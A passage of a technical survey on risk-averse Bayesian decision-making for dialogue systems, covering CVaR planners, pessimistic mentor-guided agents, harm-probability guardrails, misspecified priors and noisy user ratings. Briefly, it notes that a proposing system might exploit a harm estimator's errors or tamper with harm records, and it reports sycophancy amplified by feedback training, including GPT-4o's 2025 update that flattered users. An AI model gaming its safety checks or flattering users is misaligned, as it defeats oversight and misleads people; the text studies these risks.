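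Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, applied CVaR to a learner that doesn't know how its environment behaves. They proved that a policy's CVaR equals its expected reward against an adversary who can alter both the prior and the course of events within each possible world T. The adversary has a single budget:

δ(T) × ξ(s₀, a₀, s₁) × … × ξ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ≤ 1/α

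Here δ is the factor by which the adversary changes the prior probability of T, and each ξ is the factor for one step of the history. Because the budget covers both, the criterion makes the system cautious about replies that may be bad for everyone and replies that harm people at random. The model assumes known rewards and a visible state, so it would need to be extended for a dialogue system whose users have hidden goals.

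Rigter and colleagues tested a planner for this criterion on two simulated tasks. In one, a gambler starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds without knowing the chance of winning, which averages 91% under the prior. In the other, the task is to choose a car's route without knowing how slow each type of road is. The expected-reward planner in the table is an existing method they used for comparison.

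| Task and what the planner maximised | Mean reward | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of worst 3% | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, expected reward | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 s |
| Betting, worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 78.9 s |
| Betting, worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 17.9 s |
| Driving, expected reward | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 | 74.4 s |
| Driving, worst 20% | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 205.1 s |
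| Driving, worst 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 | 255.7 s |

In the driving task, planning for the worst 3% of cases raised their mean reward from 5.6 to 23.5 but lowered the overall mean by 41%. In the betting task, the same approach made the gambler bet almost none of its money, so it could learn almost nothing about favourable odds. Rigter and colleagues drew the true environments from the same prior that the planners used, so the table shows how much average reward is lost to caution when the prior is correct.

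Another method optimised CVaR for the average environment instead of the full range of possible ones. When set to optimise the worst 3% of betting runs, it lost all its money in those runs, because the average model underestimates the chance of repeated losses.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) later found a mistake in the theory behind planners of this kind. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* shows that a popular step-by-step method for optimising CVaR can miss the best policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. It lists Rigter and colleagues' paper among those whose claim to find the best policy is wrong.

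A small example shows the error. Half of a system's callers have easy questions, which always earn 0 points. For hard questions, the system can give reply A, which always loses 1 point, or reply B, which loses 2 points half the time and gains 2 otherwise. The mean over the worst half of dialogues is −1 with A, B or any random mixture of the two. The step-by-step method lets the adversary decide how much weight to put on hard questions, then picks the better reply for each possible weight, which gives −0.67. No real policy can achieve that, because the system has to choose its reply before it knows the weight.

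In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that the value this method calculates is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this type is best at every risk level, and advise training a separate policy for each level.

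The criticism does not affect CVaR as a measure, and the method still works for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues add that planners that track the reward collected so far are unaffected, although researchers have considered them slow. The figures in the table also remain valid, because Rigter and colleagues computed them from the rewards of 2,000 test runs and not from the planner's estimates.

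Designers still have to decide what counts as one outcome. If each user is one outcome, a planner using CVaR at 5% rejects the new reply. If the outcome is the total over 10,000 users served one at a time, the worst 5% of totals average 19,960 points, compared with 5,000 for the known reply, so the planner tries the new reply on the first user. The planner would also accept a reply that harmed a random 2% of users, about 200 people, because the worst 5% of totals would average about 6,400, still above 5,000. To protect individuals, designers have to apply the measure to each person's outcome.

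Some recent methods apply CVaR only to uncertainty about the parameters. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a learner that becomes less cautious as data accumulate, until it values policies by their ordinary expected reward. For one class of problems, the paper proves that the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The learner therefore loses less reward to caution in the long run, but it will give everyone a reply known to harm a random 2% of users if that reply has the highest expected reward.

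*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows why a system should not apply CVaR to a single best estimate. In a simulation, a car could take a short route through a hazardous square that it had seldom observed. A planner that used the observed crash frequency took risks while it had too little data, because its estimate of the crash probability was zero until the first crash. A planner that considered a set of plausible crash rates avoided the square from the start.

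CVaR can also describe the learning process itself. Bongole and Zamani (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, studied the mean regret in the worst fraction of learning runs. This measure distinguishes two learners that have similar average regret when one of them occasionally has very high regret.

In the preliminary study *Safe Evaluation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri and Trischler included uncertainty about the simulated user's behaviour in the reward. They reported more accurate evaluation and more efficient exploration. Their system learned from a simulator, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would affect live users.

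### Assuming the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their total probability to exceed β. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward across these models, then chooses the policy for which that reward is highest.

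Suppose again that the new reply has a 2% chance of being bad for everyone. At β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the model in which the new reply is harmless, because that model's 98% probability already exceeds β, and so it gives the new reply. At β = 0.99, it keeps both models and stays with the known reply. An agent that is "95% pessimistic" can therefore ignore a serious harm that is less than 5% likely.

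A very pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designers trust.

1. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor from the posterior.
2. Calculate the reward to expect in that world if the mentor takes over.
3. Add a random positive amount to the agent's own worst-case value.
4. Let the mentor act if the mentor's figure is higher than this sum, or if the agent's own worst-case value is zero.

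Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as a certain type of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world. The proof uses a copy of that world that is identical until E happens, after which all rewards are zero. c_E is the ratio of the copy's prior probability to w(μ). Until E happens, the data fit both worlds equally well, so evidence can't rule out the copy without also ruling out the true world. With a high enough β, the agent always takes the copy into account, so any plan that leads to E has a worst-case value of zero.

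Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it in advance, which is a major strength of the theorem. But the agent's models must include both the true world and the altered copy, and a program with set limits on time and memory must be able to tell whether E has occurred. Cohen and Hutter also assume the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum.

These conditions can require extreme pessimism. If the true world has a prior probability of 1% and c_E is 0.1, β must be 0.99995 for a 95% guarantee. Designers would not know the true world's prior probability or c_E. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act at first, so that the data raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

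The theorem also does not cover some harms. The mentor may cause E, and once E has happened, the agent may cause it again. Designers could treat "a second user gets dangerous advice" as a new event, but that event has its own c_E, and the bound applies to each event separately.

They also proved that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that it asks for help less and less often. Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes, and the calculation is intractable except with very simple models. The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one brings more reward, the agent learns to favour it. But under similar technical conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never does anything that the mentor would never do. The mentor would therefore have to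 try any completely new reply first and take on the risk of doing so.

### Limiting the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm separately from reward. It proposes a guardrail that checks each action before it is taken and rejects it if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Since the true probability is unknown, the guardrail uses the estimate from a plausible and cautious theory, where a theory is a full account of how the data arise.

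Their first result assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging process. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one this theory predicts. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so it provides no guarantee for the first users. A learning system also breaks the assumption, because what it has learned affects its replies and therefore the data it collects.

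The second result drops that assumption and applies from the first user onwards. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

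Suppose the new reply really is bad for everyone, a theory with a prior probability of 2%. If designers want δ to be 5%, they need an α below 0.001. The guardrail then blocks the reply until the theory's posterior probability falls to about 0.1%. No user receives the reply while it is blocked, so there are no new user data that could show it is safe. Designers would need evidence from elsewhere, such as an expert's check of the emergency number.

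The next table applies each criterion to a single user. The outcome depends on whether the 2% is uncertainty about the reply or a known rate of random harm.

| Criterion | 2% chance that the reply harms everyone | Reply known to harm a random 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Gives it | Gives it |
| CVaR at 5% | Refuses | Refuses |
| CVaR at 5%, parameters only | Refuses | Gives it |
| Pessimistic agent, β = 0.95 | Gives it | Gives it |
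| Pessimistic agent, β = 0.99 | Refuses | Gives it |
| Guardrail, α = 0.05 and C = 1% | Gives it | Refuses |
| Guardrail, α = 0.001 and C = 1% | Refuses | Refuses |

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions with unknown rewards. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the system exploded and the run ended, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each run lasted up to 25 steps, and they averaged the results over 10,000 runs. The guardrail based on the second result rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so explosions were rare but reward was low. With α near one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

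At moderate values of α, the method did about as well as a much simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior, so this test gives no clear reason to prefer the more complicated one. But the prior matched the way the researchers generated the problems, which favours averaging, and the result might have been different with a wrong prior.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk at every step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps. A much stricter limit of 0.1% per reply would still permit about ten harmful replies to 10,000 users.

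Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to practical use. Finding the cautious theories is much harder than estimating the posterior. A neural network that estimates the harm can be wrong, and the system that proposes actions might learn to exploit its errors. The records of harm are another weak point, because as long as they are accurate, the data cannot distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

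A participant in an online discussion of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* described its ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The same person agreed that trustworthy estimates of harm probably require solving eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has actually learned about the world. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a later commentary, accepts the theorems but argues that the difficulty now lies in justifying their assumptions. Designers have to show that the assumptions hold without relying on the safety that the theorems are supposed to provide. This is especially hard for the assumption that the designers included the true theory, because a posterior only compares the theories they included.

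## When the prior is wrong or the users change

Guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume a correct prior. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026), for example, proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, where a mistake is any action other than the best one. The proof assumes that the real cases are drawn from the learner's prior. Designers of a dialogue system have to write that prior before they have met the users, and they will get some of it wrong.

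### Errors that data can and cannot repair

Suppose the robot with two destinations recognizes 85% of requests correctly, but its designers expect 97% and give this guess the weight of 100 pseudo-counts. Their inaccurate prior still gives the true rate some probability, so enough confirmed requests will bring the estimate down to 85%.

A prior can also exclude the truth. Suppose the robot's true accuracy is 85%, but the designers allow only values between 95% and 100%. The prior probability of 85% is then zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of the data, so it stays zero. The posterior concentrates just above 95% and stays there, however many requests the robot mishears.

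In other cases the form of the model is wrong, so no value of its parameters describes the users. The robot's model treats each request as a fresh chance to hear correctly. Suppose instead that the robot always understands 85% of speakers and always mishears the other 15%. An accuracy of 85% is still right on average, but asking the same person again doesn't help. A robot that waits for a lead of three takes 15% of people to the wrong room instead of 0.5%. If nobody tells it about these mistakes, learning makes matters worse, because each person's answers always agree and the robot's estimate of its own accuracy rises towards 100%.

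### How much reward a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling with a wrong prior P′ to Thompson sampling with the right prior P. Over H steps, the difference in expected reward is at most

2H² × TV(P, P′) × B

B is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two actions. TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. If the prior is right except that it leaves out a type of user who makes up 1% of the population, the distance is 0.01.

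At each step, the wrong prior changes the choice of action with an average probability of at most twice the distance. Over H steps, the chance that it has changed any choice is therefore at most 2H times the distance. If it has, the loss can be up to B at each of the H steps, so the bound contains the square of H.

The bound is useful for short exchanges. At a distance of 0.01, the loss over five steps is at most 0.5B, a tenth of the 5B at stake. At 50 steps, the bound reaches 50B, the most that any policy could lose, so beyond 50 steps it gives no information. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the bound by much without further assumptions. In the hardest problems, which have many more actions than steps, the loss is about a quarter of the bound.

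The bound applies to average reward, not to the chance of a rare disaster. An intermediate result in the same proof limits the change in the probability of any event to 2H times the distance. Over ten steps at a distance of 0.01, the limit is 20 percentage points. The result therefore allows an accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance under the right prior to have a chance of about 20% under the wrong one.

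Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, derived a bound that stays useful over long periods. For K actions, T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per step is at most

√(K log K / 2T) + √(K/2 × KL)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the prior from the true distribution, another measure of how far apart they are. The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second does not. With two actions and a divergence of 0.01, the second term is 0.1, so the bound allows users to lose a tenth of the possible reward indefinitely. The divergence is infinite if the prior gives no probability to something that happens. A prior that leaves out 1% of users therefore makes this bound infinite, even though the omission counts as a small error in the first bound.

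Designers who distrust their guess can make the prior wider. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) shows, for one standard type of problem, that a wider prior adds a term for initial exploration to the regret bound, in proportion to the prior's standard deviation, and makes little difference after that. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports simulations with priors of four different shapes. Regret grew more slowly than time with all of them, but heavy-tailed and asymmetric priors made the early results more variable. An inaccurate prior may therefore do little harm over a long run but still give the first users a bad experience.

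Another remedy is to learn the prior from earlier users. Simchowitz and colleagues tried this on simulated problems with six actions and ten steps per episode. One learner estimated both the average value of each action and how the values varied together. After 5,000 episodes of exploration, it did nearly as well as a learner that had the right prior from the start. A learner that estimated only the averages levelled off much lower. The comparison leaves out the reward lost during the 5,000 exploratory episodes, each of which could involve a different person in a dialogue service.

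### A robot that trusts its hearing too much

Suppose the scoring is the same as before and the robot drives as soon as driving has a positive expected reward, which requires a belief above 90.9%. The table shows what happens under three priors, each worth 100 pseudo-counts, before the robot has learned anything. We calculated these figures ourselves; they don't come from the simulations of Png and colleagues.

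| Accuracy the robot expects | Lead it waits for | Requests per dialogue | Wrong rooms per 100 dialogues | Points per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 1.0 | 15 | −7.5 |
| 85% (correct) | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 65% | 4 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The robot that expects 97% drives after a single request. The robot that expects 65% waits for four agreeing answers, or a lead of four if some disagree, so its users lose time but almost never end up in the wrong room. It earns slightly more than the robot with the correct prior. The rule leaves out the value of asking again, so it makes the robot drive too soon, and the low estimate happens to compensate.

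Now let the robots learn, and assume that each outcome reveals whether the robot misheard. The overconfident robot keeps driving after one request until its estimate falls below 90.9%. If mishearings arrive at their average rate, this happens after t dialogues, where

(97 + 0.85t) / (100 + t) = 0.909

The solution is about 103 dialogues, during which the robot goes to the wrong room about 15 times. With the correct prior, it would have done so about three times. If the designers had given the same guess a weight of only ten pseudo-counts, the robot would have corrected it after about 10 dialogues and one or two trips to the wrong room. Chance matters more with this weaker prior, because a single mishearing in the first four dialogues is enough to change the robot's behaviour.

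If the overconfident robot can't learn anything from the outcomes, it never improves. It hears only one request per dialogue, so it never hears conflicting versions of the same request. Since each room is equally likely in advance, a robot with good hearing and one with bad hearing are equally likely to hear "bedroom" once.

A planner that looks further ahead asks more often. After one request, a robot that expects 97% accuracy estimates that driving is worth 6.7 points and asking again is worth 8.8, provided it can keep asking whenever the answers disagree. It would drive after a single request only if it expected an accuracy above about 99%. With the 97% prior it would wait for a lead of two, which cuts trips to the wrong room from 15 to 3 per 100 dialogues. Looking further ahead therefore makes up for some of the error in the prior, though practical planners often look only a few steps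 ahead.

### When caution never gets corrected

The robot that expects 65% accuracy learns faster than the one that expects 97%, because its caution makes it ask more questions. At first it hears almost six requests per dialogue, and each is evidence of how accurately it hears. Within 30 dialogues, this evidence has raised its accuracy estimate enough that it waits for a lead of only two.

Many dialogue systems show caution by avoiding a reply altogether, which produces no evidence about that reply. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a safe action succeeds half the time, while a risky one succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time. The two rates are equally likely, but the learner's prior gives the higher one a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of steps.

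If T is 1,000, the learner's prior gives the good case a one-in-a-million chance. Thompson sampling tries the risky action only when it draws that case from the posterior. With one action of each type, the chance of this happening even once in 1,000 steps is about 1 in 1,000. Half the time, the risky action is actually better, and the system then loses about 250 successes among 1,000 users. Although the inaccurate prior doesn't rule out the truth, data rarely correct it because the system almost never tries the risky action.

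Even a correct prior can keep a system from ever trying an action if the system never explores deliberately. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a series of agents who each choose the action that currently has the higher expected reward. It proves that the probability of no agent ever trying the action with the lower prior mean is at least the difference between the two prior means. If the prior mean success rates are 70% and 50%, that probability is at least 20%.

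*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior", under which leaving a given policy is very likely to ruin all later rewards. Even an agent that plans perfectly with this prior never experiments as long as the given policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the bias of such a prior can last indefinitely. Meanwhile, the agent's predictions about the policy it follows become accurate, so its records show no sign of a problem.

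Safety limits leave more actions untested. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulations in which a learner avoided any action whose expected risk was above a limit. The learner never tested some actions that may have been the best, because its prior put their risk too high. With a highly accurate prior and a strict limit, however, it almost never entered an unsafe state and learned faster than in any other setup.

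A system with an overconfident prior corrects it by harming people, though the harm may at least be noticeable. If the prior is too cautious, users may permanently miss a better service without ever learning about it. For replies that can cause serious injury, designers should still prefer a prior that is too cautious, and look for evidence that does not depend on trying the reply on live users. When the worst outcome is a poor restaurant tip, a cautious prior has little benefit, and designers should give each plausible reply enough probability for the system to try it.

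### When every available model is wrong

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) shows what Thompson sampling does in the long run when it must choose between two models and neither is right. In the paper's simplest case, there are two actions, and a different one is best under each model.

Suppose a system can give short or detailed replies. Users rate short replies 6 on average and detailed ones 7, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The table shows three pairs of wrong models. In each case, the outcome follows from which model better predicts the ratings for each type of reply.

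| Model that favours short replies (short, detailed) | Model that favours detailed replies (short, detailed) | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 4, 7 | Settles on one type of reply | 0 or 1 |
| 8, 6 | 5, 9 | Switches between them forever | 0.5 |
| 7, 6 | 4, 9 | Settles on short replies | 1 |

In the first row, each model is accurate about the reply it recommends and underestimates the other. Whichever reply the system gives, the ratings support the model that recommended it. Chance results among the first users determine which model the system ends up using, and it may settle on the worse reply permanently.

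In the second row, each model predicts too high a score for the replies it recommends. Short replies score 6. The first model predicted 8 and the second predicted 5, so the evidence moves the system towards detailed replies. Detailed replies score 7. The second model predicted 9 and the first predicted 6, so the evidence moves the system back towards short replies. The posterior never settles, even with unlimited data, so two users with the same question can receive different replies years after release, although the users as a group haven't changed.

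In the third row, the first model is closer to the truth about both replies but ranks them in the wrong order. Dai and colleagues list a loss of zero for this type of case, because in their version the closer model also ranks the better action first.

They apply the theory to a firm that is learning how price affects demand. If both of its models underestimate how strongly customers react to price, the firm can swing between a high and a low price indefinitely. If both overestimate the reaction, the firm can't swing this way, but it may settle permanently on the wrong price. When the firm has more models, they expect the posterior to settle on one or a few of them in most cases.

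An earlier paper with the same main title, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, 2025), is somewhat more encouraging. Dai proved that the posterior quickly rules out parameter values that, whatever the system does, fit worse than others. In simulations, the most probable of the remaining values did not settle, but average regret stayed fairly close to that of a correct model. A wrong model can therefore be good enough when the remaining values recommend similar actions. None of these results comes from live users, and designers cannot know in advance which case they are in, because that depends on the true ratings.

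### When the users change

Counting outcomes also assumes that a dialogue from last year is as informative as one from yesterday. For most of their results, Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information, so that early results are a reliable guide to later ones. If users change what they ask for, or new users speak differently, the model's form becomes wrong even if it was right at first.

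The more dialogues a system has learned from, the more slowly its estimates respond to a change. Suppose the robot has heard 950 of 1,000 requests correctly, so it drives after one request. Then its accuracy drops to 85%, perhaps because someone has installed a noisy fan. If it keeps all its counts, it needs another 692 dialogues before its estimate falls below 90.9%, and it goes to the wrong room about 104 times in the process. If the drop had come after only 100 dialogues at 95% accuracy, it would have needed 69 more dialogues and gone to the wrong room about 10 times.

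The usual solution is to make the robot gradually forget old dialogues. If it multiplies all its old counts by 0.99 after each dialogue, its memory never holds more evidence than about 100 dialogues would provide. It then adapts to the noisy fan after about 52 dialogues, having chosen the wrong room about 8 times.

Forgetting also has drawbacks, some of which affect safety. If a system has stopped using a reply after ten failures, the same factor of 0.99 means that after about 230 dialogues those failures count only as much as one new failure. If the reply then looks worth trying again, another user will get a bad reply. A system with a short memory can also miss rare harms. If a reply injures one user in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the last 100 users who received it were injured.

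Thompson sampling may also explore too much in a changing environment, because each change creates uncertainty that may not be worth resolving. Cai and colleagues credit this observation to Liu and others (2023).

Designers can reduce these drawbacks by discounting older evidence at different rates, depending on what it shows. Cohen and Hutter point out that in a changing environment, an action isn't necessarily still safe because a trusted mentor once took it. Evidence of safety therefore needs renewing, but a record of serious harm can keep its full weight until someone has checked that the danger is gone.

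A system can also keep its counts and test whether they still apply with a predictive check, which compares the posterior's predictions with what happens next. For the robot with 1,000 past dialogues, the posterior predicts 2.5 mishearings in the next 50 requests. An alarm triggered by seven or more mishearings would go off in about 1% of such blocks if accuracy is still 95%, and in 64% if it has dropped to 85%. At the lower accuracy, the chance of an alarm within two blocks is 87%, after about 15 wrong rooms instead of 104. The robot can then reduce the weight of its old counts and ask more questions while it learns again. If accuracy hasn't changed, the check raises a false alarm about once in 4,000 dialogues.

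The same method can reveal that a model's form is wrong. If mishearings are independent and the accuracy is 85%, two requests from the same person should disagree 25.5% of the time. If the robot always mishears certain speakers, the two requests never disagree. Twenty dialogues without a disagreement would have a probability of only 0.3% under the robot's model, so the designers would have good reason to doubt the model, even if no one had told the robot which rooms were right.

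Predictive checks cover only the actions a system takes. A system with a dogmatic prior would pass them all, because it correctly predicts the results of its own habits. Accuracy checks also depend on someone reporting errors. If half the people who end up in the wrong room say nothing, a true error rate of 15% appears as 7.5%, and a block of 50 requests sets off the alarm about 8% of the time instead of 64%.

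## User feedback as evidence

Most live dialogue systems use the user's reaction, such as a rating, a complaint, a thank-you or a hang-up, to learn whether a reply worked. Bayes' rule uses these reactions through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed reactions if the reply helps a given share of users. Designers have to assume how reactions relate to results. If they get this wrong, the posterior moves toward the wrong value, and more data only narrow the posterior around that value.

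Suppose a reply solves the problem for half of its users. Users approve 94% of the dialogues that worked and 57% of those that didn't, the rates Gašić and colleagues found while their system was learning from live callers in 2011. The share of approvals is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 75.5%. After 1,000 ratings, a system that counts every approval as a success will estimate the success rate at about 75% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which puts the true rate of 50% more than 18 standard deviations away.

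A system that knows how often users misjudge a dialogue can correct for this:

success rate = (share of approvals − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the probability of approval after a success and f the probability of approval after a failure. In the example, the formula gives (0.755 − 0.57) / (0.94 − 0.57), or 50%. The standard deviation rises to 3.7 points, so the system needs about five times as many ratings as it would if users never made mistakes. If t and f were equal, the ratings would contain no information about the success rate.

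### What callers approved in 2011

Callers in the 2011 trial were given assigned tasks, so the researchers could check each rating against a record of whether the system had supplied everything the task required. The table gives the approval rates they found. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, show how strongly a single rating should change the odds.

| Policy | Complete dialogues approved | Incomplete dialogues approved | An approval multiplies the odds of completeness by | A disapproval multiplies the odds of incompleteness by |
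|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 26% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Learning from callers | 94% | 57% | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Trained on a simulator | 94% | 68% | 1.4 | 5.3 |

The random policy behaved so oddly that callers could easily tell when it had failed. Gašić and colleagues thought that callers found failures harder to recognise when a system behaved sensibly, and tended to call those dialogues successful. Approval of the better policies was therefore weaker evidence that a dialogue had succeeded. Disapproval was stronger evidence but rarer. Callers rejected 74% of the random policy's incomplete dialogues but only 32% of the simulator-trained policy's, so a learner that relied on complaints would miss about two thirds of the latter policy's failures.

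Not all of these approvals were mistakes. A caller who forgot to ask for the postcode may have received everything they asked for, but the dialogue is recorded as incomplete. A good policy's failures are probably milder too, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Su, Gašić and Young add in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2018) that paid callers may worry that a bad rating will affect their payment. Unpaid users may not want to seem impolite, and they often hang up before giving a rating.

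In the learning trial, about 26% of all calls were incomplete but approved, and about 3% were complete but rejected, so almost nine in ten disagreements between the rating and the record made the system look better than it was.

Gašić and colleagues also compared the effects of wrong rewards and misheard speech in simulation. Giving the learner a wrong reward 30% of the time reduced its success rate much more than corrupting the user's input at random error rates of up to 50%. This is probably because the belief state let the system keep several interpretations of the user's words open and ask again, while the learner had no similar way to handle uncertainty about a reward.

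Even purely random errors can change which policy looks best. Suppose success is worth 20 points and 30% of dialogues, chosen at random, are recorded with the wrong outcome. A successful dialogue then earns 14 points on average and a failed one earns 6, before the system subtracts a point for each turn. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, so three more questions are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by at least 37.5 percentage points, rather than 15. The learner will stop questioning some callers too early, however much data it collects.

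### Leaving out disputed calls

The researchers first tried discarding the calls in which the rating and the task record disagreed. Of 1,952 recorded calls, 1,362 had consistent ratings. A policy trained on those 1,362 did clearly better with simulated users than one trained on all 1,952. Gašić and colleagues used the same filter in the 2013 live trial, which may explain why learning went more smoothly there, though they had also changed the dialogue system and its exploration settings.

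This filter works only if the developers know what each caller wants. In the trial they knew because they had written the tasks themselves, but they would have no record of a real customer's goal. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, say this makes the filter infeasible for most real tasks. They also found it wasteful, since it took about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones.

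The filter also removes failures much more often than successes. Suppose a clumsy reply solves 60% of problems and gets ratings like the random policy's, while a smooth reply solves only 40% but gets ratings like the simulator-trained policy's.

| Measure | Clumsy reply | Smooth reply |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Share of users who approve | 58% | 78% |
| Success rate among calls where rating and record agree | 62% | 66% |

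The smooth reply still looks better after filtering because the filter discarded 68% of that reply's failures. If the record is accurate, developers would rank the two replies correctly by ignoring the ratings.

### Asking only when unsure

Su and colleagues replaced the filter with a second Bayesian model, which estimates whether each dialogue succeeded. It works without knowing the user's goal.

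1. When a dialogue ends, a neural network condenses it into 64 numbers.
2. A Gaussian process compares these numbers with those of earlier dialogues and estimates the probability of success.
3. If the probability is between 15% and 85%, the system asks the user for a rating, learns from the answer and adds it to the model's data.
4. Otherwise the system treats its own prediction as the result and doesn't ask.

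The kernel of the Gaussian process has two terms:

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σ_n²

The first term has the same form as the kernel for beliefs in GP-SARSA, but it compares two dialogues, d and d′. The second term allows for random error in the ratings and applies only when a dialogue is compared with itself. The larger this term is, the less one surprising rating changes the estimates for similar dialogues. Su and colleagues fitted its size to the ratings as they came in.

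The model gives each dialogue a score with a mean μ and a variance σ², and converts these into a probability of success:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean score is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the probability is 91% and the system doesn't ask. If the standard deviation is 2, the probability falls to 75% and the system asks.

Su and colleagues trained three policies with this model, each on 850 dialogues with paid callers. The systems asked for 454 ratings in 2,550 dialogues, or about 150 per policy. Between the 500th and the 850th dialogue, callers rated 90.9% of dialogues as successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that treated every rating as correct. The difference is statistically significant, but because both figures come from callers' ratings, they show that more callers were satisfied without showing whether more received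 the right information.

The researchers also checked the 2,096 dialogues in which the system had relied on its own prediction. Callers rated 204 of these as failures, but the model correctly predicted only 52% of those failures. The system learned from the other 98 or so as if they had gone well. Because it was confident in its predictions, it never asked the question that would have exposed these errors. Designers could have the system also ask after a random 5% of such dialogues, which here would have added about 105 questions and uncovered about five of the missed failures.

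Language models can interpret what users write, so designers can also use them to filter out weak evidence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. The system scores only clear verdicts, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for an exactly right one. This avoids treating politeness as success. But if disappointed users are more likely to leave without a word, the remaining verdicts will overstate how well the system is doing.

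### Errors that cancel out and errors that users share

Random mistakes do less damage when there are many ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improves its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging, and trained models to predict the choice. A model trained on one randomly selected judgement per pair correctly predicted 71.0% of the unanimous cases. A model trained only on unanimous cases scored 70.9%, so the annotators' disagreements had largely cancelled out.

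Noise caused more trouble in testing. Training raised the models' accuracy on the unanimous cases by about four percentage points, from 66.8%, but by about one point at most on cases with a single random judgement. A developer who tested only with single judgements could miss a real improvement or decline.

Errors that many users share do not cancel out. One example is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. Someone who holds that belief is likely to rate the agreeable answer highly. More ratings from people who share the belief will make the learner more confident that the answer is good.

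OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

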